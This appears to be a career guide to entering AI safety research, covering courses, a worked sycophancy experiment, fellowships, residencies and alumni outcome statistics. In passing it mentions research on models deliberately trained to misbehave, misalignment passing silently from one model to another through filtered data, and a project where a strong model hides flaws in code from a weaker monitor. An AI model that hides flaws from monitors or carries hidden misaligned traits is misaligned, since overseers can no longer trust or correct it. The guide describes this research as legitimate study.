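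An ordinary research group will not teach a student to judge whether a result would make AI safer. Gleave recommends learning this through safety workshops, internships with safety teams and time at a research hub. A reading group can help if members first explain another researcher's plan fairly, then try to improve it, and only then criticise it.

### Postdoctoral posts and professorships

After a doctorate, people who want to become professors often take a postdoctoral post, a fixed-term research job in which they build their own publication record and can supervise junior students. This is a good time to move to a safety group if their thesis was on something else.

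Professors can contribute to the field through their students as well as their own papers, because each doctoral student they train could become a research lead. Safety organisations lack people who can supervise juniors, and professors at leading departments often have at least ten years of research experience. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* therefore encourages more people to consider starting a safety group at a prestigious university.

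Professors also have to teach and compete for grants. Funders often favour fashionable topics and researchers with papers in prestigious journals, so professors are not completely free to choose their research.

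## Learning the skills and producing a first result

A computer science graduate can go from ordinary programming to a first small piece of safety research in about 350 hours, or roughly eight months at ten hours a week. This doesn't require another degree, and all the teaching material is free.

| Step | Hours | The learner can go on when they can |
|---|---|---|
| Python and mathematics | 30 | Work out a small network's gradients by hand and get the same numbers as the computer |
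| Training and modifying a transformer | 40 | Load GPT-2's published weights into their own code and reproduce its predictions |
| ARENA, two of its five parts | 150 | Repeat an exercise on a different model without looking at the solution |
| Introductory safety course | 30 | Explain which danger a safety method addresses and how the method could fail |
| Replication of one paper | 60 | Reproduce its main graph, or explain why theirs looks different |
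| Original project | 40 | Publish a result that a stranger could check |

The figure for the safety course is its official length, and the one for ARENA is based on participants' estimates. The others are rough guesses for someone who already programs well. A complete beginner may need several hundred more hours, while a machine learning engineer can skip the first two steps.

### Python, mathematics and a first transformer

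ARENA expects proficiency in Python and a foundation in linear algebra, calculus and probability, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). A good way to test the mathematics is to calculate the gradients of a two-layer network by hand. The gradients measure how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. The learner can then check the answers against those from PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks that calculates gradients automatically.

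A transformer is the type of neural network behind most modern language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists, partly with information from earlier tokens. The output is a probability for every possible next token, and training makes the correct one more probable.

Learners should build a small transformer and train it on simple stories until it produces recognisable sentences. They can then load the weights of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, into their own code. If the code is right, it will give almost exactly the same probabilities as the standard version. As a first modification, they could switch off one component at a time and measure how much worse the predictions become.

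### What ARENA teaches

ARENA runs a course of about five weeks in London and covers participants' costs. The course that began in May 2026 attracted 571 applications, and 27 people started it, according to ARENA. Most people will therefore have to study the online version. Participants estimated how long each of the four taught parts would have taken them alone:

- Fundamentals, 2.6 weeks. Learners practise PyTorch, build image classifiers and write their own program for calculating gradients.
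- Transformers and interpretability, 2.4 weeks. They build GPT-2, then study its internals with probes, sparse autoencoders and other tools. This is the largest part of the online curriculum, with 12 sets of exercises according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026).
- Reinforcement learning, 3.3 weeks. They program agents that learn from rewards, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to a language model.
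- Evaluations, 1.3 weeks. They decide which danger to test for, write test questions, build AI agents and learn to use Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing library.

A newer fifth part, on alignment science, has five sets of exercises, each taking one or two days. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in other ways.

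Few people need every part before starting a project. Interpretability and evaluations together take about 150 hours and prepare learners for many kinds of empirical work. For someone who wants to change how developers train models, reinforcement learning is a better choice than one of those two. The time estimates may be too low because they come from people who had already been taught by experts. However, *ARENA learning experience* reports that its writer spent only eight hours on an older version of the transformer and interpretability material, but skipped some of it.

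Participants rated their own skill in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the 2026 course and 7.3 afterwards. These ratings show that they felt more confident, but don't measure their ability to do good research. One participant said the main benefit was structure and motivation rather than faster learning. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* recommends the study groups on ARENA's Slack, which can give people who study alone some of that structure and motivation.

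### An introductory safety course

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants do two to three hours of reading and writing, then discuss the material with about eight others and an expert in a two-hour video call. The course covers alignment, interpretability, evaluations, control and ways to oversee systems whose work is hard to check. Participants need to know roughly how companies train language models, and BlueDot has a two-hour course for those who don't.

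The *Roadmap* puts BlueDot before ARENA. This is the better order for anyone who is unsure whether safety interests them, because they can find out before spending 150 hours on exercises. Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* takes 75 minutes. MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes a longer curriculum for people who would rather read on their own or start a local group.

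### Replicating one paper

The best paper to replicate has public code, uses a small open model and makes one central claim. Reproducing a single graph is enough for a first result. Some ARENA exercises are guided replications. For example, *New ARENA material* describes probe exercises that reproduce *Geometry of Truth* and Apollo's work on detecting deception. Learners could do one of these first, then choose a paper without a worked solution.

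BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offers 25 hours of project work with weekly advice from an expert, and ends with a published write-up. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR and repeated existing evaluations in Inspect. BlueDot gives priority to people who have taken its safety course.

When the numbers differ from the paper's, the learner should look for the reason before trying anything new. The cause could be a newer version of the model, a different prompt or a mistake in the code. Once the result matches, they can change one thing, such as the model or the language of the questions, and see whether the finding still holds. People often find their first original question this way.

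### A first project from question to write-up

Suppose a learner wants to know whether language models trust people with impressive titles too much. This matters for safety because companies may use models to check human work, and a model that gives in to a mistaken professor would check it poorly. A good question for a 40-hour project is whether one small open model gives up correct answers more often when the user claims to be a professor. Asking whether models in general are sycophantic would be too broad.

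She takes multiple-choice science questions from a public benchmark and puts them to the model until it has answered 200 correctly, which takes about 300 questions. She then continues each conversation in three separate versions:

1. The user names a particular wrong option as the right answer and asks the model to answer again.
2. The user sends the same message but adds that they are a professor of the subject.
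3. The user only asks the model to answer again.

The message without the title is the baseline. With only the professor's message, she could not tell whether the model changes its answer because of the title or because of the disagreement. The message with no suggestion shows how often the model changes its answer anyway. Before running the experiment, she writes down the three messages, the number of questions and the statistical test, so that she can't adjust them later to get a better result.

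The experiment needs about 900 answers. If each is 200 tokens long and the model generates 50 tokens a second, producing them all takes about an hour. If a rented graphics processor costs $2 an hour, ten hours of mistakes and reruns would cost $20.

She tries 20 questions first. On three of them, only the professor's message changes the model's answer, and on one, only the baseline message does. Chance could easily explain this difference. If the title had no effect, each of these four questions would be equally likely to go either way, and four tosses of a fair coin give a split of three to one or more uneven 62.5% of the time.

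Across all 200 questions, the professor's message changes 42 answers (21%) and the baseline message changes 24 (12%). Both messages change the answer on 14 questions, so she can't use those to judge the title's effect. Only the professor's message changes the answer on 28 questions, and only the baseline message does on ten. A fair coin tossed 38 times would give a split at least this uneven about once in 200 attempts, a calculation called an exact McNemar test. She estimates that the title raises the rate of changed answers by nine percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly three to 15.

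Her result would be much weaker if she had tried ten titles and reported only the most impressive one. At the usual 5% threshold, ten independent tests of titles that have no effect would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. She can try several titles, but should then test the best one on questions she hasn't used.

Statistical tests can't reveal a flaw in the experiment's design. For instance, the professor's message is longer, and any extra sentence may have the same effect. She can check this by replacing the title with an irrelevant remark of the same length, such as that the user is writing from a train. She should also repeat the experiment on a second model. Anthropic's automated researchers study did a similar check and found that the best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

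A write-up of two or three pages is enough. It should explain the question and the risk, give the exact messages, show the result with its range, and link to the code and all the conversations. It should also mention failed attempts and state that she tested only two small models on one kind of question. If the title had made no difference, the result would still be worth publishing.

### What AI coding tools can and can't do for a beginner

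A coding agent could write most of this program in an afternoon, so the learner can spend more of the 40 hours on the design and on reading the model's answers. Agents are also good at drawing graphs and explaining unfamiliar code. Using agents well is itself a skill, and one of the topics that participants in the 2026 course most often asked ARENA to add.

The learner still has to choose the question. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, thinks models are bad at proposing experiments and recognising which results matter. He says they have improved fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check. This is one person's opinion about a fast-changing technology, but even if he is wrong, a beginner who lets an agent choose the question will get little practice at choosing one.

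An agent can also do excellent work on the wrong problem. On a website where AI agents try to solve open mathematical problems, some have produced valid proofs for incorrectly stated problems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. In the professor experiment, an agent's program might search each reply for the letter B and count "I still don't think it's B" as a change of answer. The program would run without errors and produce a convincing graph.

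Several quick checks would catch many such mistakes. The learner can read 25 conversations from each version and compare her count with the program's. If she puts the same message in both versions, the program should find almost no difference. She should also calculate one percentage by hand and ask the agent what happens to replies that the program can't interpret, because the program may silently leave them out.

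References need checking too. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Opening every paper cited in a small project takes an hour or two.

In October 2026, a Korean ninth-grader published a mathematical result obtained with code from Claude, and admitted that he could not verify every detail himself. Seo In-suk, a mathematician at Seoul National University, said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *15-year-old claims AI helped crack 300-year-old math puzzle* that authors must understand every aspect of their work and be able to answer questions about it. Beginners in AI safety would be wise to meet this standard, because interviewers are likely to ask about their work.

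### Part-time programmes that can lead to a first paper

Working with a mentor makes it easier to turn a small project into a paper. The part-time programmes below are unpaid but free to join.

| Programme | Format | Admission |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Three months, online | 20% of people who applied to three to five projects in autumn 2025 |
| AI Safety Camp | About three months, online | More selective than SPAR |
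| MARS | One full-time week in person, then online | More selective than SPAR |
| Apart | Three-day online hackathon, then a studio of four to six weeks, then a fellowship of four to six months | 5–20% of hackathon submissions reach the studio, and 40% of studio participants reach the fellowship |

The information about Apart and the comparisons with SPAR come from the *Roadmap*. If its figures are right, only 2% to 8% of hackathon submissions lead to the fellowship. But the hackathon takes one weekend, and a team can still use its work if Apart doesn't invite it back.

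SPAR is the default choice for most beginners because of its size, with more than 130 projects in spring 2026. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, its acceptance rate in autumn 2025 was 13% for people who applied to one or two projects and 33% for those who applied to six to ten, though the difference may be partly because people who applied to more projects were more committed. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, so a beginner with the right skills has a much better chance with a little-known mentor than with a famous one.

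There is little evidence of how well these programmes work. SPAR reports that past participants have published at NeurIPS and ICML and found jobs in AI safety, but this doesn't show how many did so or how they would have done without the programme. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS. They thought its projects were weaker, but also that its participants were more junior. Applicants to any of these programmes should ask how many teams in the last round finished a paper.

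According to the *Roadmap*, many people will probably need several part-time programmes before they have a strong result, and moving into full-time safety research usually takes a year or more. Applications to join AI Safety Camp teams were open from 13 to 29 November 2026. Anyone who missed that round could start with a hackathon or their own project.

### Writing directly to a researcher

Beginners can also look for a mentor without joining a programme. A busy researcher is more likely to answer a specific question than a general request for guidance, and a proposal with a clear scope makes the question easy to judge. The proposal should fit on one page and state the question, the risk it concerns, the first result, the next experiment, and the time and money required.

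The learner in the example could write to a researcher who studies sycophancy. She would begin with her nine-point difference and a link to the code, then propose testing whether extra training against sycophancy removes the difference. Her plan might compare two versions of an open model over six weeks, at ten hours a week and a cost of $50. She would also say what result would make her abandon the idea, and ask for 20 minutes to discuss whether the comparison is fair.

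This request is small enough for the researcher to decide quickly. If the conversation goes well, the person asking can send the new results on the promised date and ask about regular meetings then. If nobody answers, one reminder is enough before she tries someone else, perhaps a doctoral student in the same group.

### Courses without end and papers without a purpose

Some people keep taking courses because there is always another topic they don't understand. A course also feels safer than a project, since someone has already checked that the exercises work. One remedy is to set a date for starting a replication and learn anything else only when the project requires it.

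Other people finish a project that has little to do with any risk. Making a small image classifier slightly more accurate is good practice, but calling it "robustness" doesn't make it safety research. Before starting, a learner can ask what a safety team would do differently depending on the result. If there is no plausible answer, the project needs a different research question.

Papers help a career. The *Roadmap* ranks a paper at a top conference well above a forum post, and workshop papers below those in the main programme. But a beginner eager to publish may choose questions because reviewers will like them, or rush out a weak paper and learn little. Papers are also getting easier to produce, so a mentor who sees one on a CV now has more reason to ask what its author did. NeurIPS found that detection software flagged 273 of 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track as making substantial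 use of AI-written text throughout.

### The dispute over Algoverse

Some companies charge students for help with producing a paper. The best-documented dispute about this in AI safety concerns Algoverse, which runs two programmes. Its main programme charges tuition and takes about five to ten hours a week for 12 weeks, according to Algoverse's *AI Research Program*. Its AI Safety Fellowship, which began in the winter of 2025–26, is funded by donors and free to participants. The *Roadmap* recommends only the fellowship.

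A reader of the *Roadmap* objected to it including Algoverse. He described Algoverse's main programme as "pay-to-play" and aimed mostly at high-school students, who pay around $3,000 for a roughly 70% chance of a NeurIPS workshop paper. He also cited unflattering coverage in the Guardian. To him it looked like the college admissions industry had moved into research, and he thought one bad programme should make people suspicious of the whole provider.

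Algoverse's founder, Kevin Zhu, replied that tuition pays for mentoring, advice and computing, much as it does in a master's degree. He said many students can't get into a university research group because they attend the wrong school or live in the wrong place, and that Algoverse gives substantial financial aid. He argued that reviewers hold its papers to the same standard as everyone else's, and that much of the paid programme's research is about safety. He agreed that the flood of submissions was a problem, but called Algoverse's share a "rounding error" and the Guardian article misleading.

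The reader then counted Zhu as a co-author of ten of the 223 papers (4.5%) at one NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Algoverse (2025) announced that NeurIPS had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students. Both could be right about the numbers, since 60 papers is a small share of the thousands at the conference but could be a large share of those at a single workshop. The *Roadmap*'s author said the paid programme made him uneasy too, and kept the free one on his list.

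A student who pays around $3,000 mainly to get a publication may be disappointed, because workshop papers count for less than main conference papers, and a paper with several authors shows little about what each of them can do. Paying for a mentor doesn't make a paper bad, and Zhu is right that access to research is unequal, but adults who can program have little reason to pay because SPAR, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot's sprint are free. Anyone still considering a paid programme should ask who chooses the research question, how many projects each mentor supervises, and how many recent papers were accepted at a main conference rather than a workshop.

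## Full-time fellowships and residencies

Full-time fellowships in AI safety usually last two to five months, pay a stipend and admit at most about one applicant in ten. Residencies are a newer and much better-paid version for people who have already led research or engineering elsewhere.

### From a match to a paper

MATS, whose initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is the largest of these programmes. In each cohort, MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, who work at frontier companies, government institutes and non-profits. Applicants choose "streams", each led by one mentor or by several who share an area of research.

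How a fellow gets a project depends on the stream. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes two arrangements. At the Alignment Research Center, the mentor and fellow discuss possible projects and choose one that fits the centre's goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows there work on several projects, and some have more than one mentor. In the "megastream", which combines many mentors in empirical research, fellows hear project pitches and can pitch their own before MATS matches them. Someone who already has a research idea should ask which arrangement a stream uses, because the mentor's ideas may take priority.

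A hypothetical engineer is testing whether a cheap model can detect flaws that a stronger model hides in code. She spends the first two weeks reproducing an earlier result and agreeing with her mentor on the question the project should answer. By week four she has tried the experiment on 50 programs, and the cheap model has flagged almost all of them, including the harmless ones. Her mentor suggests first setting a fixed number of false alarms, then measuring how many real flaws the model detects. The full experiment takes five more weeks, and she spends the last three weeks writing a draft.

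Most mentors have other jobs, so a research manager helps the fellow with practical matters beyond the science itself. At Pivotal, a London fellowship, the manager meets each fellow weekly to help narrow the project, remove obstacles and plan a career. During the spring 2024 extension of MATS, research managers also held weekly meetings and helped fellows prepare papers for conferences.

Mentors seem to value this help. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median mentor told MATS that research management was worth $3,000 to them, saved them four productive hours and let them accomplish 10% more. These figures are the mentors' own guesses, and there was no comparison group of fellows without managers.

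For summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. If a rented graphics processor costs $2 an hour, the computing budget pays for three running continuously for the full 12 weeks, which is plenty for experiments on small open models. According to Larkin, the cohort that starts in January 2027 gets $2,000 a week for computing, twice the weekly rate for summer 2026.

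The stipend is modest for an experienced engineer. Someone who left a $174,000 job for 12 weeks would lose about $40,000 in salary and receive $15,000, though free housing in Berkeley would make up part of the difference. A new graduate may give up little or no income.

About 75% of MATS fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The whole stay can then last 9 to 15 months, which is closer to a first research job than to a course. The extension also gives employers more time to see whether a fellow can work independently. Fellows who have to return to a job or degree after 12 weeks miss much of this benefit, and are better off planning a project they can finish in that time.

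### Terms and acceptance rates

The table compares MATS with six other programmes. It gives the terms for the most recent cohort with available figures, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Programme | Length | Place | Pay | Cohort size | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | Berkeley, London or remote | $15,000 | About 120 (summer 2026) | 4–7% |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Berkeley or London | $3,850 or £2,310 a week | 32 (autumn 2025) | About 1.6% |
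| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Berkeley or remote | Monthly stipend, amount not announced | – | – |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London | £15,000 | – | – |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | London | – | About 25 (summer 2026) | About 3% |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Cambridge, England | Stipend, amount not listed | – | – |
| Astra | 5 months | Berkeley | $8,400 a month | – | – |

The 4–7% acceptance rate for MATS is self-reported, as is Pivotal's rate. The MATS figure is consistent with its summer 2026 round, in which about 120 of about 2,200 applicants (5.5%) got offers. The terms for LASR, ERA and Astra come from Larkin's November 2026 directory, which lists an acceptance rate of 3–10% for selective full-time programmes as a group.

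Anthropic's programme looks the hardest to enter, with 32 fellows chosen from over 2,000 applications in autumn 2025. Anthropic planned the pilot for 10 to 15 people and now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025, so the current acceptance rate could be higher or lower, depending on how fast applications have grown.

Anthropic's fellowship also pays the most of the programmes with a published figure. Anthropic advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week for its May and July 2026 cohorts, about three times what MATS pays and twice what Astra pays. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the total at a little more than $65,000 over four months. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing, more than MATS gave for the whole of summer 2026. MATS provides housing, which narrows the gap in pay for people who would otherwise have to rent a room in Berkeley.

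Anthropic's fellows are no longer all safety researchers. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Making training faster could easily be capabilities research, so applicants who want to reduce risks should check the track as well as the programme.

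The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows get mentors, computing support and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. This rules out any project that needs a model's weights or OpenAI's training data. The limit matters less to someone who wants to build a benchmark or study how people respond to a model's explanations. OpenAI invites applicants from human-computer interaction and social science.

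LASR Labs puts its fellows in small teams that take one project from idea to publication. This suits people who like working with others, though each person's contribution may be harder to identify. Pivotal and ERA cover governance as well as technical research. One technical fellow listed in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* has a doctorate in psychology and uses ideas about the human mind to study how AI systems mislead people.

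Astra is for people moving into full-time safety work or starting an organisation and does not require previous safety experience. According to *Astra Fellowship*, the January 2026 cohort received career coaching, help finding a job and visa support.

The shorter programmes can also be extended, and for most people the length in the table is only the initial period. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. In a later round, Pivotal accepted about 90% of extension requests.

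### What fellows work on

In one project from Anthropic's programme, fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after strict filtering of the numbers, but only if both models had started from the same base model. A company that trains one model on another's output could therefore pass on a flaw that nobody would notice by reading the data.

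Another Anthropic fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of its safeguards for models that need stronger protection. Fellows on another project released software for tracing a model's intermediate steps, so researchers outside the company can run experiments like the one about Dallas and Austin on supported models.

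Anthropic's programme and the MATS megastream offer almost the same research topics. Both include AI control, security, models' internals, model welfare, and overseeing systems whose work is hard to check. Both also include "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem safely. An applicant can therefore prepare for both programmes with one project.

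Pivotal's sample of mentors and topics is more mixed. It includes mechanistic interpretability, tests of control methods, evaluations of biological risk, legal tests for AI systems and strategy for middle-sized countries. Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind offered a project on whether a model's explanations are faithful to its reasoning, which would suit someone with a background in explainable AI.

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg tried to survey topics across the field. He had been applying for short research posts in AI safety, mostly without success, and had read many lists of mentors and projects. He collected the public lists from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, labelled each project or stream with research themes, and analysed the labels. He treats each fellowship project as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation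 should learn.

SPAR offers far more projects than Pivotal, so its mentors would dominate any count that includes each project once. Two of the four programmes are part-time, and the count omits company fellowships. The labels also depend on judgement, since a project that uses a probe to monitor an agent could count as interpretability, control or both.

Project lists show what mentors are offering, which is different from what employers need. A mentor may offer an interpretability project because it can be done on one GPU in three months. Work that needs access to a frontier company's systems is hard to offer to outsiders, even if several teams are hiring for it.

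Programmes can also deliberately change which research topics they support. After winter 2023–24, MATS decided that interpretability took up too much of its research portfolio and planned to support mentors in AI governance. Applicants now choose among tracks in empirical research, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and computing infrastructure. A topic with many mentors in one cohort may have far fewer a year later.

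Individual applicants can also use Garg's method. If they label the projects in two or three current lists, they can see which of their skills many mentors want and which topics depend on one mentor who may not return.

### Residencies for senior people

MATS also accepts experienced professionals, but a professor or an engineer with 15 years' experience may not want to join a cohort of recent graduates on $1,250 a week. Two residencies for experienced professionals opened in the second half of 2026.

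The Anthropic Residency lasts six weeks, three months or six months. Anthropic wants professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers who intend to move to AI safety full-time. Residents don't need a background in machine learning and are given time to study it. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. Applications for the first round closed on 22 November 2026.

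Each resident gets a computing budget and an Anthropic mentor. Possible mentors include Ethan Perez, who leads the Alignment Science team, and Sara Price, who came from data science and leads Alignment Training. Anthropic prefers residents to work in San Francisco but allows remote work, especially for short stays. Most of its permanent research jobs require a move to San Francisco, so somebody who can't relocate should find out early what other jobs the residency might lead to.

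Anthropic argues that, as models improve, the most important research skill is increasingly the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing, which senior people in other fields often already have. Employers told MATS much the same in late 2025. But Anthropic's researchers outline the problems residents work on, so a resident may at first have little chance to use this skill. A six-week stay is probably best used to find out whether the work appeals. Six months leaves more time to learn the field and then propose something new.

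The MATS Residency is for people who want to follow their own agenda. It lasts 6 to 24 months, and MATS accepts up to 30 residents a year in three tracks:

- **Bridge** is for experienced researchers from neighbouring fields who need time to build a record in AI safety, such as a machine learning professor on sabbatical. It does not suit people who are new to research.
- **Anchor** is a two-year staff post for people who want to develop an independent agenda without doing a doctorate or a postdoc.
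- **Incubation** is for people starting a research agenda or an organisation. A founding team can apply together if at least one member has shown research ability.

Larkin lists salaries of $155,000 to $285,000 a year, up to $25,000 for relocation, and no preset limit on computing. Residents spend at least a third of their time in a MATS office in Berkeley, London or Washington. The next application round opens in March 2027.

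Over six months, the MATS post pays at most about $142,500, while Anthropic's pays at least $175,000. The MATS post offers more freedom and can last four times as long. MATS looks beyond titles and formal publications when selecting applicants, and explicitly invites people whose best work is confidential. That could help an engineer who has spent years on security systems that nobody outside the company has seen.

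Anthropic advertises a third programme, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, at $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. It is for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, who test and improve how well Claude reasons in their subject. This could improve Claude's reasoning about AI safety, but much of the work makes the model more capable, so the programme is not strictly a safety residency. Applicants must already have the right to work in the United States.

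### How many alumni stay in the field

MATS stated in 2026 that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. It did not cite a survey, give a response rate or define safety work, so readers can't check how it obtained the figure.

In 2024, 46% of MATS alumni answered a survey, and 78% of those respondents were doing alignment work. Based on the survey alone, the share of all alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were, to 90%, if all of them were.

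The true share is probably between these extremes. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it, but some of the alumni who didn't reply surely had safety jobs and were just busy. For the true share to reach 80%, about 82% of those who didn't reply would have had to be working on alignment, a higher rate than among those who did. The 2026 figure covers security and other safety work as well as alignment, so it could be higher for that reason alone.

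MATS could narrow the range with little work by looking up the jobs of 50 randomly chosen alumni who did not respond. If 25 of them worked on alignment, the best estimate for all alumni would be 63%, with a margin of error of roughly seven or eight percentage points.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. If it asked nearly all of its 446 alumni, about 28% answered. If the 80% figure had come from this survey, the true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 22% to 94%.

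MATS warns that the people who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper bound on what the programme achieves. The analysis's table and summary also disagree. In the table, 83% to 100% of respondents from each cohort are at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives 50% to 80% or more at safety non-profits or companies. Different definitions might explain the gap, but until MATS publishes them, neither set of numbers is a good guide to an applicant's prospects.

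Anthropic has better information about how many fellows it hires, and reports that over 35% of those from past cohorts later joined it full-time to work on safety. It stated in its advertisement for the 2026 cohorts that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers, and in a later announcement that over 65% had published work. These two figures are harder to compare because some papers may not have been published and fellows in recent cohorts may still be writing.

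Participants' ratings are even less informative about careers. MATS fellows rated their programme 9.4 out of 10 on average, and Pivotal fellows rated the quality of theirs 8.8. Pivotal cautions that such scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses a dataset of more than 600 fellowship alumni rather than relying on one programme's account of itself. It doesn't establish how many were still in safety jobs one, two or three years after their fellowship. Someone who joins a bank after a six-month funded extension would look like a success in a survey taken during the extension.

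### What the fellowship itself changed

Suppose that 80% of MATS alumni work in safety, and that 70% of all alumni would have found safety jobs without the programme. MATS would then have changed the outcome for only about one in eight of the alumni now in the field.

MATS could learn far more about its fellowship's effect by tracking the people it almost admitted. In summer 2026 each stream ranked its applicants, made offers to the top ones and put others on a waiting list. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an offer are probably similar in ability and motivation, so if those above it later do much better, the fellowship is a likely reason.

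For example, MATS might follow 60 people from each side of the admission line for two years and find that 48 of the fellows (80%) and 36 of the others (60%) work in safety. The fellowship would then have raised the share by about 20 percentage points. A survey of a cohort of 120 would count 96 safety researchers, but only about 24 of them would be working in the field because of MATS. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 36 points, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts to narrow that range.

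The comparison has to include everyone, whether or not they answer a survey. It should also group them by the first decision, because some people on the waiting list get a place when others decline. It describes only applicants near the admission cutoff, so it may not apply to the strongest fellows, who might have needed MATS less or gained more from a good mentor.

Some applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS will go to LASR or Astra instead. Comparing MATS fellows with this group would then show how much more MATS helps than the alternatives, which is useful to an applicant with several offers. A donor deciding whether the field needs fellowships at all would want to compare fellows with people who did no fellowship.

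Even a large difference between fellows and near misses could exaggerate how much the field has grown. If a fellow gets a job at Apollo that a near miss would otherwise have got, the comparison shows one more success among fellows and one fewer among near misses, but Apollo still has only one new employee. This is a realistic possibility. In the 2025 survey, the benefit of MATS that alumni mentioned most was increased research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, but 30 people mentioned a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills can make the field more productive, while a CV or a reference may mostly change who gets the job. References can still help the field if they help employers choose better people.

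MATS already links its survey to application records going back to its fourth cohort, so it may well be able to identify applicants it narrowly rejected. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* lists the counterfactual effect among the questions worth answering, but offers no way to estimate it from data on alumni alone.

An applicant can do a rougher check in an evening. ERA publishes its fellows' names and biographies, so the applicant can look up everyone in a cohort from two years ago and see what those with a similar background are doing now. Checking the whole cohort is important because the alumni whom programmes name in announcements are usually the ones who did well.

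## Applying and judging the odds

An application to an AI safety programme can take an afternoon or most of a working week. One applicant, yeedrag, published a log of seven applications from the 2025–26 season, which took about 60 hours in total and led to three offers.

| Programme | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MATS | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, internship | 3 | No decision at the time of writing |
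| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| Astra | 15.5 | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |

The 22 hours spent applying to MATS consisted of four on the general form, 13 on questions from individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Astra accepted the same coding score and references, which saved some time. One person's results are a poor guide to anyone else's, particularly because people with several offers are probably more willing to publish their results.

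### What each stage tests

Most people who apply to MATS don't reach mentor review. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) covers the summer 2026 round. It is an unsigned analysis that seems to use the programme's own records but isn't on its website. According to its section *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 804 reached mentor review. Mentors evaluated 519 of them further, usually with a work test or an interview, and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers.

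Applicants have to show on the form that their experience is relevant. In that round, a language model graded their materials against a marking scheme. For empirical research, half the score was for research skills, 35% for technical skills and 15% for soft skills. MATS multiplied the research mark by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they wanted to join. A physicist with perfect marks could lose a fifth of the total this way, so applicants from other fields should explain how their experience relates to those projects. For winter 2027, MATS also set a 20-minute test of reasoning with numbers, probabilities and shapes.

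Jacob helped organise Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals, and read many of its 700 or more applications. He says most of the avoidable failures came from people who didn't understand the field's priorities. The organisers interviewed nearly everyone who explained those priorities clearly. Selecting this way may reward agreement as well as knowledge, though Jacob says he didn't want people to guess the "correct" answers.

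References show whether someone who has seen the applicant work would recommend them. In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. Part of the gap must come from experience, since people with such referees have usually already worked in the field. References from a manager at an insurance company and a professor who had supervised an unrelated paper were good enough for yeedrag's applications to Astra and ERA.

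Coding tests check whether someone can write and change a program under time pressure. The MATS test yeedrag took required many changes to earlier code, so untidy early work caused trouble later. yeedrag got full marks but no offer, and knows people who got in with 480 out of 600. LASR's test surprised yeedrag because it was mostly about classical machine learning and statistics. It helps to find out what a test covers beforehand.

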